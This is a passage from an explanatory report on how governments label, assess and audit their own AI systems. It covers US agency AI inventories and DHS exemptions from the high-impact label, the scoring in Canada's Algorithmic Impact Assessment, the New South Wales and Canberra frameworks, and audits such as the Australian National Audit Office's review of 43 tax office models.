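A low share doesn't prove that anyone chose the wrong labels, and individual entries are more useful to examine. In 2024 HHS had four uses under the earlier, similar labels for AI that affects rights or safety. By 2025 it labelled none of them high-impact. One is a Palantir system in the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which looks after migrant children who arrive without a parent or whom officials have separated from one. Border officers send the office free text about the parent and the reason for the separation, and the system extracts the facts and checks whether any are missing. HHS decided that the tool is not high-impact because it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and nobody bases a decision mainly on its output. Anex-Ries objects that the margin for error is extremely small when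 the subjects are separated children. The objection is reasonable, because an extraction error could lead staff to look for the wrong adult, but the previous manual method was, by the department's own description, inconsistent.

In another case, the inventory alone doesn't show whether a label changed because the tool changed or only because its description did. In 2024 the refugee office listed an AI tool that sorted reports about the safety of released children and recommended which to read first. The 2025 list has a very similar tool under a different title, with no mention of priorities and no high-impact label. If the office removed the ranking, the system is safer, and the rules may have helped. If it only rewrote the entry, the children whose reports the tool ranks low have lost a protection.

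*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 in 2025, or 12.3%. The comparable figures for 2024 were 351 uses and 16.5%. The number of high-impact uses rose, but the total grew faster, so most of the fall in the share need not reflect relabelling. Among roughly 1,000 uses matched between the two years, 85% of those with a risk label in 2024 kept one. Agencies downgraded 32 and upgraded eight. They justified more than half of the downgrades by arguing that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the downgraded uses were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. The study also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required safeguard information, so a correct label did not guarantee that an agency had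 done the required safeguard work.

### Homeland Security's inventory, January to October 2026

The Department of Homeland Security includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active AI uses labelled high-impact, 108 labelled not high-impact, and 46 labelled "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. If the department had kept the presumption for all 46, nearly half of its active uses would have been high-impact instead of a quarter.

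Two ICE tools show what the high-impact label changes. Agents use the phone app Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face or fingerprints and compare them with government records. ICE and CBP began using it in May 2025 and labelled it high-impact. In January 2026 ICE had not finished its impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts, and the app had no fail-safe or appeal process. Because of the label, the public could at least read that these safeguards were missing.

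Palantir's ELITE tool (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) uses generative AI to extract information such as addresses from warrants and criminal records for officers looking for people to deport. Homeland Security put it among the 46, saying that "its outputs are limited to normalized address data" and don't form a principal basis for decisions. The department therefore had no safeguard fields to fill in, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone tested how often the tool produces the wrong address.

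The department missed the April deadline. It had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though the memorandum had given a year's notice. In July it posted a revision dated 12 June. In the revised entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE answered the question on monitoring with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no monitoring results or error rate. EconoTimes reports that ICE says it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP runs.

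FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the two versions entry by entry. CBP had downgraded a system that travellers use to confirm their identity on a phone, without giving a reason, and had erased its earlier answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this perhaps the most troubling entry: "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." OMB's form asks the safeguard questions only about high-impact uses in full operation, so an official may have cleared the fields because they no longer applied, but the public still lost the information. The department did explain its downgrade of a visa database, saying that the tool works as an advanced search function.

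ICE moved its tool for capturing and analysing licence plates back to pilot status, again without giving a reason, and deleted the answers, all of which had read "in-progress". The tool had been in operation since September 2025, so it is hard to see how it could still be a trial of a "proposed" use. It is also hard to see how passing drivers could opt out. If the chief AI officer certified the pilot, the certificate would be the document to ask for.

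The revision also retired four uses. One was the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019 on people living in the community during their immigration cases. It rated each person from one to five on how likely they were to disappear. ICE dropped this established high-impact system within months of the deadline, but FedScoop's account contains no official reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended. The inventory would look the same if a contract had expired, so the retirement may or may not be a case of oversight constraining deployment. ICE also retired a tool that scored job applicants' CVs with OpenAI's GPT-4. It had started using that tool in January, while pre-deployment testing was still under way.

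Some changes increased scrutiny. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, had a screening tool called Answer Engine upgraded to high-impact and supplied information on its safeguards. This was the only upgrade to high-impact. ICE corrected the entry for a translation tool used in immigration interviews. The January list had shown the tool as still in development, but the new entry gave a starting date of June 2025, so it had been running for about a year before the public list showed it in use.

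A revised Department of Homeland Security directive on AI, which took effect in September, allows the chief AI officer to waive "any requirement" in it, including its prohibitions. One of these bans the use of AI for improper large-scale surveillance. That ban is relevant to a $125 million contract ICE awarded the same month for services that would enable it to monitor a million people. ICE said it would check any AI used in that work against the directive. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Bowman objects that the officer can lift a prohibition with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

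MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes the limits on the clause. The officer must consult other officials and document the technical and operational reasons for a waiver, and cannot authorise an exception to law, regulation or government-wide policy. Waiving one of OMB's seven practices would therefore still require the full procedure in M-25-21. But the directive also covers the department's intelligence work and national security systems, where the seven practices do not apply. The new clause removes more protection there, because the directive may be the main rule in force.

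### When human review becomes the reason for exemption

Homeland Security justifies most of its 46 exemptions by arguing that the AI only supports a decision that a person makes. The department has said that ELITE is not supposed to be a "primary basis for enforcement actions" and that officers manually review the data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal investigation branch, gives similar reasons for several of its planned tools.

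The agencies have some support in the text. Under a footnote to M-25-21, AI can be part of a decision process in one of the presumed categories without being high-impact, if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis. Counting every tool an officer consults as high-impact would also force agencies to write full assessments for search engines and transcription software, leaving less time for the dangerous systems. And human review can be serious when investigators expect questions in court. FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* reports that Peter Hatch, an official at Homeland Security Investigations, said his branch must be able to check AI outputs against source documents because defence lawyers can demand to see anything used to build a criminal case. Hatch contrasted this with CBP and the Coast Guard, which have special powers that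 don't require probable cause, so the argument from human review is weaker for much of the department's other work.

The memorandum's text also supports the critics. It allows a high-impact finding "whether there is or is not human oversight", so the presence of a reviewer cannot settle the matter. The AI also doesn't have to be the only basis, or even the main one. The definition requires only "a" principal basis, which allows for several, although people often paraphrase it as "the" principal basis. Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the agencies exploit this phrase. Froude points out that an AI system has already selected what to include and what to ignore by the time an officer reads its output, and that the officer cannot unsee that output.

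Taken alone, that argument would make any software that influences a reader high-impact, and the label would lose its purpose. Froude's example of the Autonomous Surveillance Tower is stronger. The tower watches a stretch of border, detects moving objects that are likely to be people, and alerts agents. The department exempted it on the ground that the AI "merely alerts" agents to the kinds of object it has learned to recognise. Agents can check an alert by going to look, but they cannot watch the whole border themselves. The alerts therefore largely determine where they go and whom they meet, and nobody reviews what the tower did not flag.

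Two questions therefore distinguish a supporting tool from a principal basis better than asking whether a person was involved: would the officer have acted on this person without the output, and does anyone look at the cases the system passed over? ELITE could be either, depending on how officers use it. If an officer already has a name and a warrant and uses the tool only to find the address faster, it is close to a search function. But Froude describes it as an app for mapping potential deportation targets in an area. If officers choose a neighbourhood because the map shows many targets there, the output is a principal basis for their being there, even if they verify every address.

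The personnel office's 2026 guidance on hiring tools, which FedScoop reported, extends the same exemption to every agency, although pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Experiments can test how well reviewers correct AI in practice, but the agencies' exemptions generally cite no evidence on this.

Homeland Security's new directive requires human oversight only when a use of AI is high-impact, MeriTalk reports. The previous version required it for AI that affected rights or safety, and for any AI used in significant or final decisions. The new rule is circular, because a tool can lose the high-impact label on the grounds that a person reviews its output, and the directive then no longer requires anyone to oversee it. The department is still barred from relying solely on AI for arrests, searches or the denial of benefits, but an agent who glances at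 the output and adds one other fact may satisfy that rule.

### Checks to run on an inventory

Anyone with a spreadsheet can do most of these checks. It helps to start with sources outside the inventory, because a missing system has no entry to examine. The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot, for example, appeared in federal contract records but not in the inventory. An easy way to find omissions is to search those records for the agency and its known AI vendors, then look for each project in the inventory.

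The next step is to compare successive versions of each inventory. This requires saving a copy of each one when it appears, since agencies may replace the file without notice. The changes to look for are missing entries, lowered risk labels, systems moved back from operation to pilot or development, and safeguard fields that have become empty. OMB requires an agency to show a retired use in the next inventory before dropping it, but allows the agency to remove uses that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion. Homeland Security removed from its inventory a tool that had sorted travellers' queries to the Transportation Security Administration since December 2024. It gave no reason, so a reader cannot tell which rule it applied.

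Matching entries takes some care because agencies may remove the identifying numbers from the public version and sometimes rename a tool, as the refugee office seems to have done. Searching by vendor, office and purpose will find some of these entries. The website *AI Use Case Inventory* shows two versions of Homeland Security's list side by side.

The written reason for each downgrade is worth requesting, because the memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of every such decision, or to state that they have made none. It helps to cite the memorandum in the request, because OMB's later reporting instructions describe how to publish waivers but not these decisions. A good reason covers what the output is, what else the official has to go on, and what happens to the people the system does not flag. If the reason would fit any tool with a human user, such as "outputs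 are reviewed before action", a reader should request the full document under freedom-of-information law. For a pilot, the equivalent request is for the chief AI officer's certificate and the planned end date.

The most revealing check is to compare the date an agency assessed a system with the date it launched it, but the inventory gives only the launch date. It records whether the agency did an assessment, not when. The official who accepted the risk must sign the assessment, so a reviewer can get the missing date by asking for the signed page. If the signature is later than the launch, the assessment cannot have influenced the decision to launch, though it may have changed the system afterwards. For systems already running in April 2025, the fair comparison is with the deadline of 3 April 2026. Answer Engine went live after that deadline, on 11 June 2026, so a signature dated 12 June or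 later would mean that the agency had skipped the assessment before launch.

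## How an impact assessment turns answers into requirements

The US memorandum lists what an impact assessment must cover, but agencies decide how to write one. In Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a department answers a fixed set of questions about its system, and the total points for its answers put the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines which safeguards the department must provide under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Published results can show the points for every answer, so outsiders can recalculate the total.

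### How Canada's score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, last updated on 28 May 2026, describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce that risk. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Up to 55 points come from the data the system uses, 52 from its effects on people, 22 from the project, 17 from the system, 15 from the algorithm and 8 from the type of decision.

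The mitigation answers can earn up to 77 points: 10 for consultation and 67 for data quality, fair procedure and privacy. A department that earns at least 80%, or 62 points, deducts 15% from its raw score. A department with fewer points deducts nothing, and extra points don't increase the deduction. The result is the current score, and its percentage of 169 determines the level.

| Level | Share of maximum | Points out of 169 | Main requirements that start at this level |
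|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | 0–42 | A published, general explanation of common decisions |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | 44–84 | Expert review, public notice, and an explanation to each person refused a benefit or service |
| III, high | 51–75% | 87–126 | A person makes the final decision; staff take training courses; the deputy head approves the system |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | 129–169 | Staff repeat the training; the Treasury Board approves the system |

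The official bands use whole percentages, so a score of 43 points (25.4%) falls between Levels I and II. Scores of 85, 86, 127 and 128 also fall between two levels. For these five scores, a reader has to rely on the level printed on the results.

The last column follows the directive's 2023 text. The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, so anyone checking a recent system should look up the current Appendix C. Expert review, which the directive calls peer review, still starts at Level II.

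The department chooses the reviewers, who may be academics, government specialists, researchers from a nongovernmental organisation or a contracted vendor. It needs at least one reviewer at Level II and at least two at Level IV. It must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production. Some duties apply at every level, such as testing the data for bias, consulting lawyers and telling people how to challenge a decision.

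For the people affected, the most important boundary is probably the one between Levels II and III. Software may decide without direct human involvement up to Level II, but from Level III the process must include specific points at which a person can intervene, and a person must make the final decision. The deputy head, the department's most senior official, must also approve any system at Level III or above.

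### A published assessment, worked through

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for its Machine Learning Workload project shows how a real system was scored. When new information arrives about an employment insurance claim, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. This creates about 300,000 work items a year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It could then close the "no change" cases and assign the others to officers.

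The answers added up to 30 points:

- **Data, 18 points.** The system uses personal information (4 points) in decisions about the same people (2), combines several sources (4) and connects to other IT systems (4). Four smaller answers added 1 point each.
- **Impact, 9 points.** Partial automation added 2 points. The department rated every effect on people as small, brief and reversible, and each of those seven answers added 1.
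- **Everything else, 3 points.** These came from the consequences of not deploying the system (2) and the type of decision (1).

The department answered "No" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable, although they are people who have lost their jobs or otherwise need the benefit. That answer added no points to the score.

The maximums were lower then, at 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The raw score of 30 was therefore 24% of the maximum, which is Level I. The department had 29 mitigation points and needed 37 for the deduction, so the current score stayed at 30. At Level I, the department needed no peer review, notice to claimants or special approval.

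The department planned to catch mistakes by having officers check a random sample of the closed cases and recalculate whenever a claimant asked. The missing notice weakens the second safeguard, because an underpaid claimant who doesn't know that software closed the case has little reason to ask.

### One answer, two levels

The same official had already assessed a very similar model using an older version of the questionnaire. That assessment, also from Employment and Social Development Canada, gave the model 27 points and put it at Level II, which meant it needed a peer review and a notice. The later model scored higher but was put at a lower level because the newer questionnaire was longer and had a higher maximum score.

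A different answer to one question would have reversed this. On the first form, the official answered "Yes" to whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added 3 points. On the second form, the answer was "No". If the question was still worth 3 points, another "Yes" would have raised the total to 33, or 26%, and put the later model at Level II. Neither form includes a reason for the change. Public attention may have faded, but an outsider could not tell from the published documents.

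Only the earlier form estimates the loss if the model wrongly closes an underpaid claimant's case, which is $300 at the median and $900 on average. Both forms put the model's accuracy at identifying "no change" cases at 90%. But according to the earlier one, only around 10% of recalculations change anything, so a program that labelled every case "no change" would also be right about 90% of the time. The department may have measured something more demanding, such as how many underpaid claimants the model finds, but the forms don't make this clear. The accuracy figure had no effect on the score.

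### How a system can cross a threshold

Suppose a federal department wants software to decide applications for an emergency housing grant, and the system has a raw score of 88 and a mitigation score of 61. Under the current maximums, the raw score is 52%, so the system is at Level III and a person must make every final decision. The mitigation score is one point short of the deduction.

The team could get to Level II in two ways. It could disconnect the software from other IT systems and have staff copy the files across by hand. That connection added 4 points on the employment insurance form. If it adds the same here, removing it would lower the score to 84, or 49.7%. Or the team could earn one more mitigation point, for example by consulting an outside group. The score would then be 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, or 44%. Either way, the software could then refuse a grant on its own, without the deputy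 head's approval, although it would make the same errors as before.

The deduction matters only near a boundary between levels. It lowers the level of systems with raw scores of 44 to 49, 87 to 99 and 129 to 149, and leaves most others unchanged. A form completed by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC, 2023) scored 52 points for risk and 35 for mitigation, and got no deduction. Measured against the 2024 maximums, it was two mitigation points short, but the deduction would have left it at Level II anyway.

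There is a reasonable case for the deduction, since it rewards teams for audit trails and appeal procedures that they might otherwise skip. But those steps can also remove the requirement for a human decision. A competent official might have prevented a wrongful refusal that an audit trail only helps to reconstruct afterwards.

Teams can also see the effect of each answer before they commit to it. The Government of Canada's online questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the score and invites people to use it "as many times as you need". This helps teams find safer designs, but it also helps them find which answers are easiest to change to lower the score. A single score just below a boundary doesn't prove that a team did this, but a department whose scores repeatedly fall there deserves a closer look.

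### New South Wales: sixteen questions and a rule for referral

NSW used to let agencies judge their own level of risk. Its redesigned AI Assessment Framework, reported on 27 January in *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies* (Pollock, 2026), starts with 16 questions on matters such as the system's autonomy, its data and the decisions it influences. Digital NSW says the answers now automatically determine a low, medium or high rating before anyone considers safeguards. Agencies answer a second, longer set of questions only for higher-risk systems.

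*Building Trust in Government AI*, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, explains the logic of the NSW method, which CSIRO helped to develop. Canada's assessment adds up points, so low scores elsewhere can hide a serious problem in one area. The NSW method first applies rules that pick out dangerous features and combinations, such as sensitive data with no way for people to get a mistake corrected. It then calculates a score as a cross-check. The designers also listed 32 critical uses in advance, including health diagnosis, and deliberately avoided questions like "Have you used X safeguard?" Otherwise, promising a safeguard would be the easiest way to lower a rating.

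CSIRO reports that it tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases and that the logic consistently identified the high-risk ones. Only 20 of the use cases were reference cases with a known correct rating. The test also started from a description of each system, so it could not measure what happens when a team describes its system too favourably. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, argues that an agency can no longer complete the assessment and decide for itself that nothing more is needed. The agency no longer decides the rating, but it still supplies the answers that produce it.

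Agencies must now refer every system rated high or critical to the state's AI Review Committee, whatever safeguards they plan. The previous rule depended on the risk that remained after safeguards, so an agency confident in its own safeguards could keep a project away from the committee unless it was worth over $5 million, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A medium-risk system no longer goes to the committee on its rating alone.

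The framework can make safeguards such as a human rights impact assessment compulsory, but the committee can only advise. An agency must ask for the committee's advice on a critical system but may launch without following it, because agencies keep "full decision-making authority", according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*.

A new state policy has since changed the first step. Gliddon (2026) reported in August, in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, that agencies must register every AI use and then assess those for which the registration process requires it. The policy does not cover software that follows fixed rules. If the revenue office's unlawful debt recovery system, which caused the original scandal, worked that way, the policy would not apply to systems of that kind.

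### A simpler scheme in Canberra

The Australian Capital Territory Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft* uses risk levels instead of points. A team rates risks such as discrimination, wrongful fines and bad advice on a scale from none or very low to very high. Each ethics principle then gets a rating based on the highest risk and the number of risks rated medium or above. Low-risk projects proceed, and medium- or high-risk projects go to the government's AI Advisory Group.

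The ACT draft handles unknown answers more cautiously than Canada does. Under the draft, teams should treat unanswered questions as mid-range risk and start with a closely monitored pilot. Canadian teams that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which is strict for a mitigation question but makes the system look safer than it may be for a risk question.

The draft also shows why someone should check the form's logic. One question is whether the system could cause significant or irreversible harm even after the planned mitigations. A team that answers "Yes" documents its response and moves on, while a team that answers "No" has to pause the project if its system is already operational. This reversal is almost certainly a copying error, since the same instructions follow the neighbouring questions, where they make sense.

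The draft of the ACT Government's *ACT AI Assurance Framework* let low-risk projects clear themselves. The published version (2025) requires teams to submit every completed form to the Advisory Group before an official can approve the project. WA Government guidance keeps the draft's arrangement in Western Australia, where low-risk projects need no further action and the others go to a board.

A risk rating can also block a use. Australia's Department of Finance will not approve AI that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards, according to a statement collected by ANU Cybernetics. But this gives officials who want a tool a strong reason to rate the remaining risk as low.

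### Signs that an assessment has gone wrong

The team that wants the system often fills in the form, so a reader can start by comparing the respondent's branch with the branch that runs the project. Repeated or contradictory answers also suggest that nobody independent read the form. On the later employment insurance form, the department gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in answer to six different questions, including why the effects on people's rights would be small. It also received 4 risk points because the system connects to other IT systems, and 1 mitigation point because the system's information stays in a closed system with no such connections.

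The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, which drew on interviews at the Treasury Board, reports that IT staff did most of the work on the early Canadian assessments and that quality improved when departments used mixed teams. Nearly half of the assessments published at the time came from the immigration department, possibly because other departments automate fewer decisions or publish less. The Secretariat has since issued a guide to make the answers more consistent. But a witness who had worked on the directive told MPs that departments had asked what standard they had to meet and that nobody had developed one, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

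An assessment may also come after the launch. Readers can compare the release date on Canada's Open Government Portal with the date in a press release or contract. The wording of the assessment can also be a clue. The earlier employment insurance form says that the model "has been used" to sort claims, which suggests that it had already run, although other sentences describe the benefits as still to come. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, an official review by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists the timing of publication among the challenges.

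A department cannot describe a vendor's algorithm that it has never been allowed to examine. Under the directive, a department that buys proprietary software must secure the government's right to access and test it, and to let outside parties audit it. The contract should include these rights. If it doesn't, and the answers about the algorithm all score zero, the department may not know the true answers. Sometimes the government itself keeps the details secret. According to the immigration form, the system's rules "may not be disclosed to the public", to protect the integrity of the immigration system.

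Finally, a score can go out of date. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after a significant modification. In the first employment insurance form, the department justified its low impact rating by noting that the claims were old and inactive. That reasoning would no longer hold if it later used the model on active claims, where a mistake could reduce someone's current income. An old version number on the form, or a system description that no longer matches what the department says elsewhere, suggests that the score is out of date. A recent modification date on the portal is only weak evidence that the assessment is current, since staff may have just corrected a typing error.

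### Whether the process improves designs

Evidence from NSW gives some support to the claim that frameworks improve systems without stopping them. Brookes's *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* reports that the review committee passed a dozen assessments in its first year, all of which needed changes to pass. One assessment covered a facial matching project to speed up checks on people who work with children. These cases meet the test of a materially changed deployment only if the changes affected the systems and not just the paperwork, which is unclear from the article's summary.

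The employment insurance form is evidence to the contrary. The department reported that it had no process for granting and revoking access to the system, no way for users to give feedback and no means of producing reasons for a recommendation. The team could have fixed each of these gaps, but the department only lost mitigation points for them, and at Level I the score did not oblige anyone to act.

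Canada's procedure could show which of these accounts is more typical. Departments should complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before production, but they need to publish only the second version. An access to information request for the first version would let a reader compare the two answer by answer. The assessment probably improved the system if the raw score fell because the team stopped collecting some of the personal data, but not if the team changed a "Yes" to a "No" and left the system the same.

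## Checking that the assessments were done: what public auditors found

An outsider can recalculate a published score, but usually can't tell how many assessments an agency never did. Public audit offices can find out, because they have a legal right to see the agency's files. They report to parliament and are independent of the ministries they examine.

### How an auditor tests a commitment

The basic method has four steps, and a journalist with enough documents could follow it too.

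1. List the systems in use. The agency supplies a list, and the auditor compares it with other evidence, such as contracts or what the agency has told parliament.
2. Match each system to a completed assessment. A draft doesn't count, but one assessment may cover several systems.
3. Compare three dates: when the rule took effect, when an official approved the assessment and when the system went live. A missing assessment may not be a breach if the system is older than the rule.
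4. Pick a sample of systems and ask for evidence that the promised controls operate, such as test results and monitoring reports.

An auditor also needs a standard to measure against. The Dutch government had none for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor, wrote one and published it with *Understanding algorithms* (2021). According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an account of the project in a journal for public auditors, the Court also tested the framework on algorithms in use. It was able to analyse them and found that they "were not black boxes", so their complexity was no excuse for leaving them unaudited.

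### The tax office's 43 models

The most detailed audit of this kind is the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). Ten auditors read emails and records, met officials and walked through the systems, at a cost of about A$893,000. On 14 May 2024 the tax office was using 43 AI models it had built itself. Most estimate the risk that a taxpayer's claims break the rules, or how tax agents influence their clients' returns. The tax office said none makes a fully automated decision. But 13 trigger automated actions, such as sending a taxpayer a "nudge" message or selecting a case for compliance work.

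Since January 2022 the tax office has required a data ethics assessment for every new or significantly changed use of data. In August 2024, 32 of the 43 models (74%) had no completed assessment. Some of the models were older than the rule, so the 74%, the audit's best-known figure, is not the rate at which the tax office broke its own rule.

| Models in production | Number | Without a data ethics assessment |
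|---|---|---|
| New since January 2022 | 22 | 12 |
| Older, but significantly changed according to the tax office | 2 | 2 |
| Older and not significantly changed, according to the tax office | 19 | 18 |
| All | 43 | 32 |

By the tax office's interpretation, 24 models needed an assessment and 14 of them (58%) lacked one. The Australian National Audit Office found that this interpretation did not match the tax office's guidance, which counts "changes or updates to the data, model or model suite" as significant. The tax office replied that a change to the data is significant only if it could affect ethical risks. If all the older models had changed significantly, the share without an assessment would be 74%.

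The newest models were assessed more often. Ten of the 14 that went live between July 2023 and May 2024 had an assessment, whereas none of the other eight new models did. However, this improvement may come from a single document, because just two data ethics assessments covered the 11 assessed models between them, and ten of the 14 newest models belong to one project, which compares tax agents with one another.

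The list of 43 did not cover all of the tax office's AI. In September 2024 the tax office told the auditors that, apart from some chatbots and call-centre tools, it was not using AI for anything else. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI, starting in 2016, to process 36 million documents and find links between people and companies of interest. It had since retired the original models, but in January 2025 it said it was using commercial software containing AI for similar work. The auditors might have missed this use if they had relied on the list alone.

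### Assessments that came after the launch

The audit looked closely at the models that check claims for work-related expenses, which are costs people pay to earn their income. The tax office launched its main risk model for these claims in August 2021 but completed a data ethics assessment only in December 2024, while the audit was under way. The assessment was not yet compulsory when the model was developed. But the data ethics team asked the data scientists, who worked in the same division, for an update in December 2023 and again in February 2024, and got no reply.

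The privacy check was late too. The tax office drafted it in April 2021 without the project sponsor's approval, and completed an approved version about 11 months after the launch. It concluded that a full privacy assessment was unnecessary because the project involved existing business processes. In the ethics assessment, the tax office also decided that the law permitted every aspect of the activity, without having sought legal advice on these models.

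In November 2021, the tax office also set up a Data Ethics Review Panel for difficult cases, but by April 2024 it had never met. Since most models had no assessment, few difficult cases could have reached it.

### The controls in practice

For the fourth step, the auditors asked for evidence of each control on the 14 models that went live between July 2023 and May 2024.

| Control | Models with evidence, out of 14 |
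|---|---|
| Business approval before launch | 14 |
| Signed memo confirming that the model ran successfully | 12 |
| Different people built and deployed the model | 12 |
| Data ethics assessment | 10 |
| Technical performance measures | 1 |
| Assessment of bias and fairness during development | 0 |
| Tests by the staff who would use the model | 0 |
| Monitoring of effects, such as revenue or staff time | 0 |
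| Ongoing monitoring of reliability and fairness | 0 |

The tax office was good at recording that somebody had approved a launch, but had much less evidence of what the approval was based on. Some of the approvals also look doubtful. Officials had signed checklists stating that all 33 design documents for the 14 models were "reviewed and accepted", but the auditors found no evidence of approval for 15 of the documents. The tax office said that it finalises these documents when it delivers a model and may record the updates elsewhere.

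The weak monitoring was partly excusable. All 14 models had been live for less than a year when the auditors checked. Ten were unsupervised, meaning they look for patterns in data without examples of right answers, and the tax office said technical measures for such models were difficult to develop. But it could still have recorded how often its staff found a real problem after a model flagged a tax agent. The tax office also had no set criteria for retraining or withdrawing a model, so even with good monitoring, staff would not have known when to act.

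### Seven recommendations and what followed

The auditors judged the tax office's arrangements "partly effective" and made seven recommendations:

1. Manage its AI strategy under its normal project rules.
2. Define who is responsible for AI, including for each model.
3. Review the risk that it misuses data and add controls for AI.
4. Complete the missing ethics assessments and check that staff follow the ethics framework.
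5. Write policies for designing, developing and deploying models.
6. Measure whether the AI strategy works.
7. Keep better records.

The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations. None of them was to suspend a model until its assessment was complete, so models could keep running while staff did the overdue assessments.

The auditors listed ten improvements that they saw during the audit, including a new governance committee, a single template for ethics assessments and the late assessment of the expenses models. They said it was unclear whether the audit had prompted these changes, and they did not check whether the tax office had made them properly.

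The Australian Taxation Office published its official response, *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025), on the day of the audit and described in it what the agency would do next. The agency also narrowed its promise of human oversight. It had previously said that a person always makes decisions that affect its clients, but in the response it promised this only for a decision that "adversely impacts taxpayers". The agency could therefore let a model wrongly clear a dishonest return without breaking the promise.

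According to the audit, the tax office expected to finish a register of its models by March 2025, an AI policy by December 2025 (a year later than first planned) and a monitoring system by December 2026. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. The tax office was one of only four that told the public they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, a trade magazine report. That is some evidence of openness, but it doesn't show whether the tax office has completed the missing ethics assessments.

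The tax office was probably not unusual. By 30 June 2024, 56 federal bodies had told the Australian National Audit Office that they used AI, up from 27 a year earlier. Of these, 20 had no internal policy on AI use and 41 had none on AI assurance. The number of users has grown since. In late 2025, 87% of the 175 agencies in a National Archives survey used AI, according to IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* (2026).

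### New South Wales: registers with gaps

The New South Wales state auditor covered AI in two successive annual reports on the largest agencies. The 2025 report counted 357 AI tools, including some pilots, at 21 of the 26 agencies, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*. Fifteen of the 21 said they kept a central inventory, and fewer than half had a formal AI policy. The auditor recommended better AI governance by June 2026, according to IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector*.

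The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026), published in August, looked more closely at ten agencies that use AI heavily or could gain much from it. All ten had a register. Six recorded every AI use, but the other four recorded only uses they had already assessed under the state's framework. The second step of the audit method does not work on a register of that kind, because systems that skipped the assessment are not on it.

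The auditors also examined 15 AI projects and found that agencies had applied the framework to 13 of them, a far better result than the tax office's. However, the sample would have favoured assessed projects if the auditors chose it from the agencies' registers. The other two projects were in use before the framework existed. The state does not specifically require retrospective assessments, but the auditors pointed out that the framework applies throughout a system's life, so agencies need to assess existing systems too. Four of the 15 projects had no cyber security risk assessment.

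Agencies had again given more attention to formal responsibility than to detailed controls. All ten had considered who was accountable for their AI, but only five had considered its specific risks in their risk management. Only one had considered them in its procurement, although vendors are increasingly adding AI to products that agencies already use.

An assessment can also be done inadequately. The state's revenue office, which had run the unlawful debt recovery system, prepared a detailed risk assessment for automation and AI in its fines and debt work in 2023 and 2025. Cyber Daily reported that the auditor found gaps in some of these assessments, including incomplete risk ratings and missing detail on controls.

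The 2026 report includes one example of good practice. Since July 2024 the state has used AI to pick out photographs of drivers who may not be wearing a seatbelt properly, and the project was among the first to go to the AI Review Committee. At least three people review each potential offence before the state issues a penalty, and the system promptly deletes images that show no offence. The transport agency identified the legal changes it needed early enough for parliament to pass them in 2023. These are substantial safeguards, but the case study doesn't separate what the committee changed from what the agency had already planned, or say how often the reviewers reject the AI's selections.

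### The Netherlands: nine algorithms, then three a year

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined individual algorithms instead of one agency's whole portfolio. The Court used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms from nine organisations and tested each against its own framework. The sample included simple tools, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address, and systems that partly automate decisions on housing benefits. Six of the nine did not meet the basic requirements. Because the Court chose the algorithms by risk, this doesn't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

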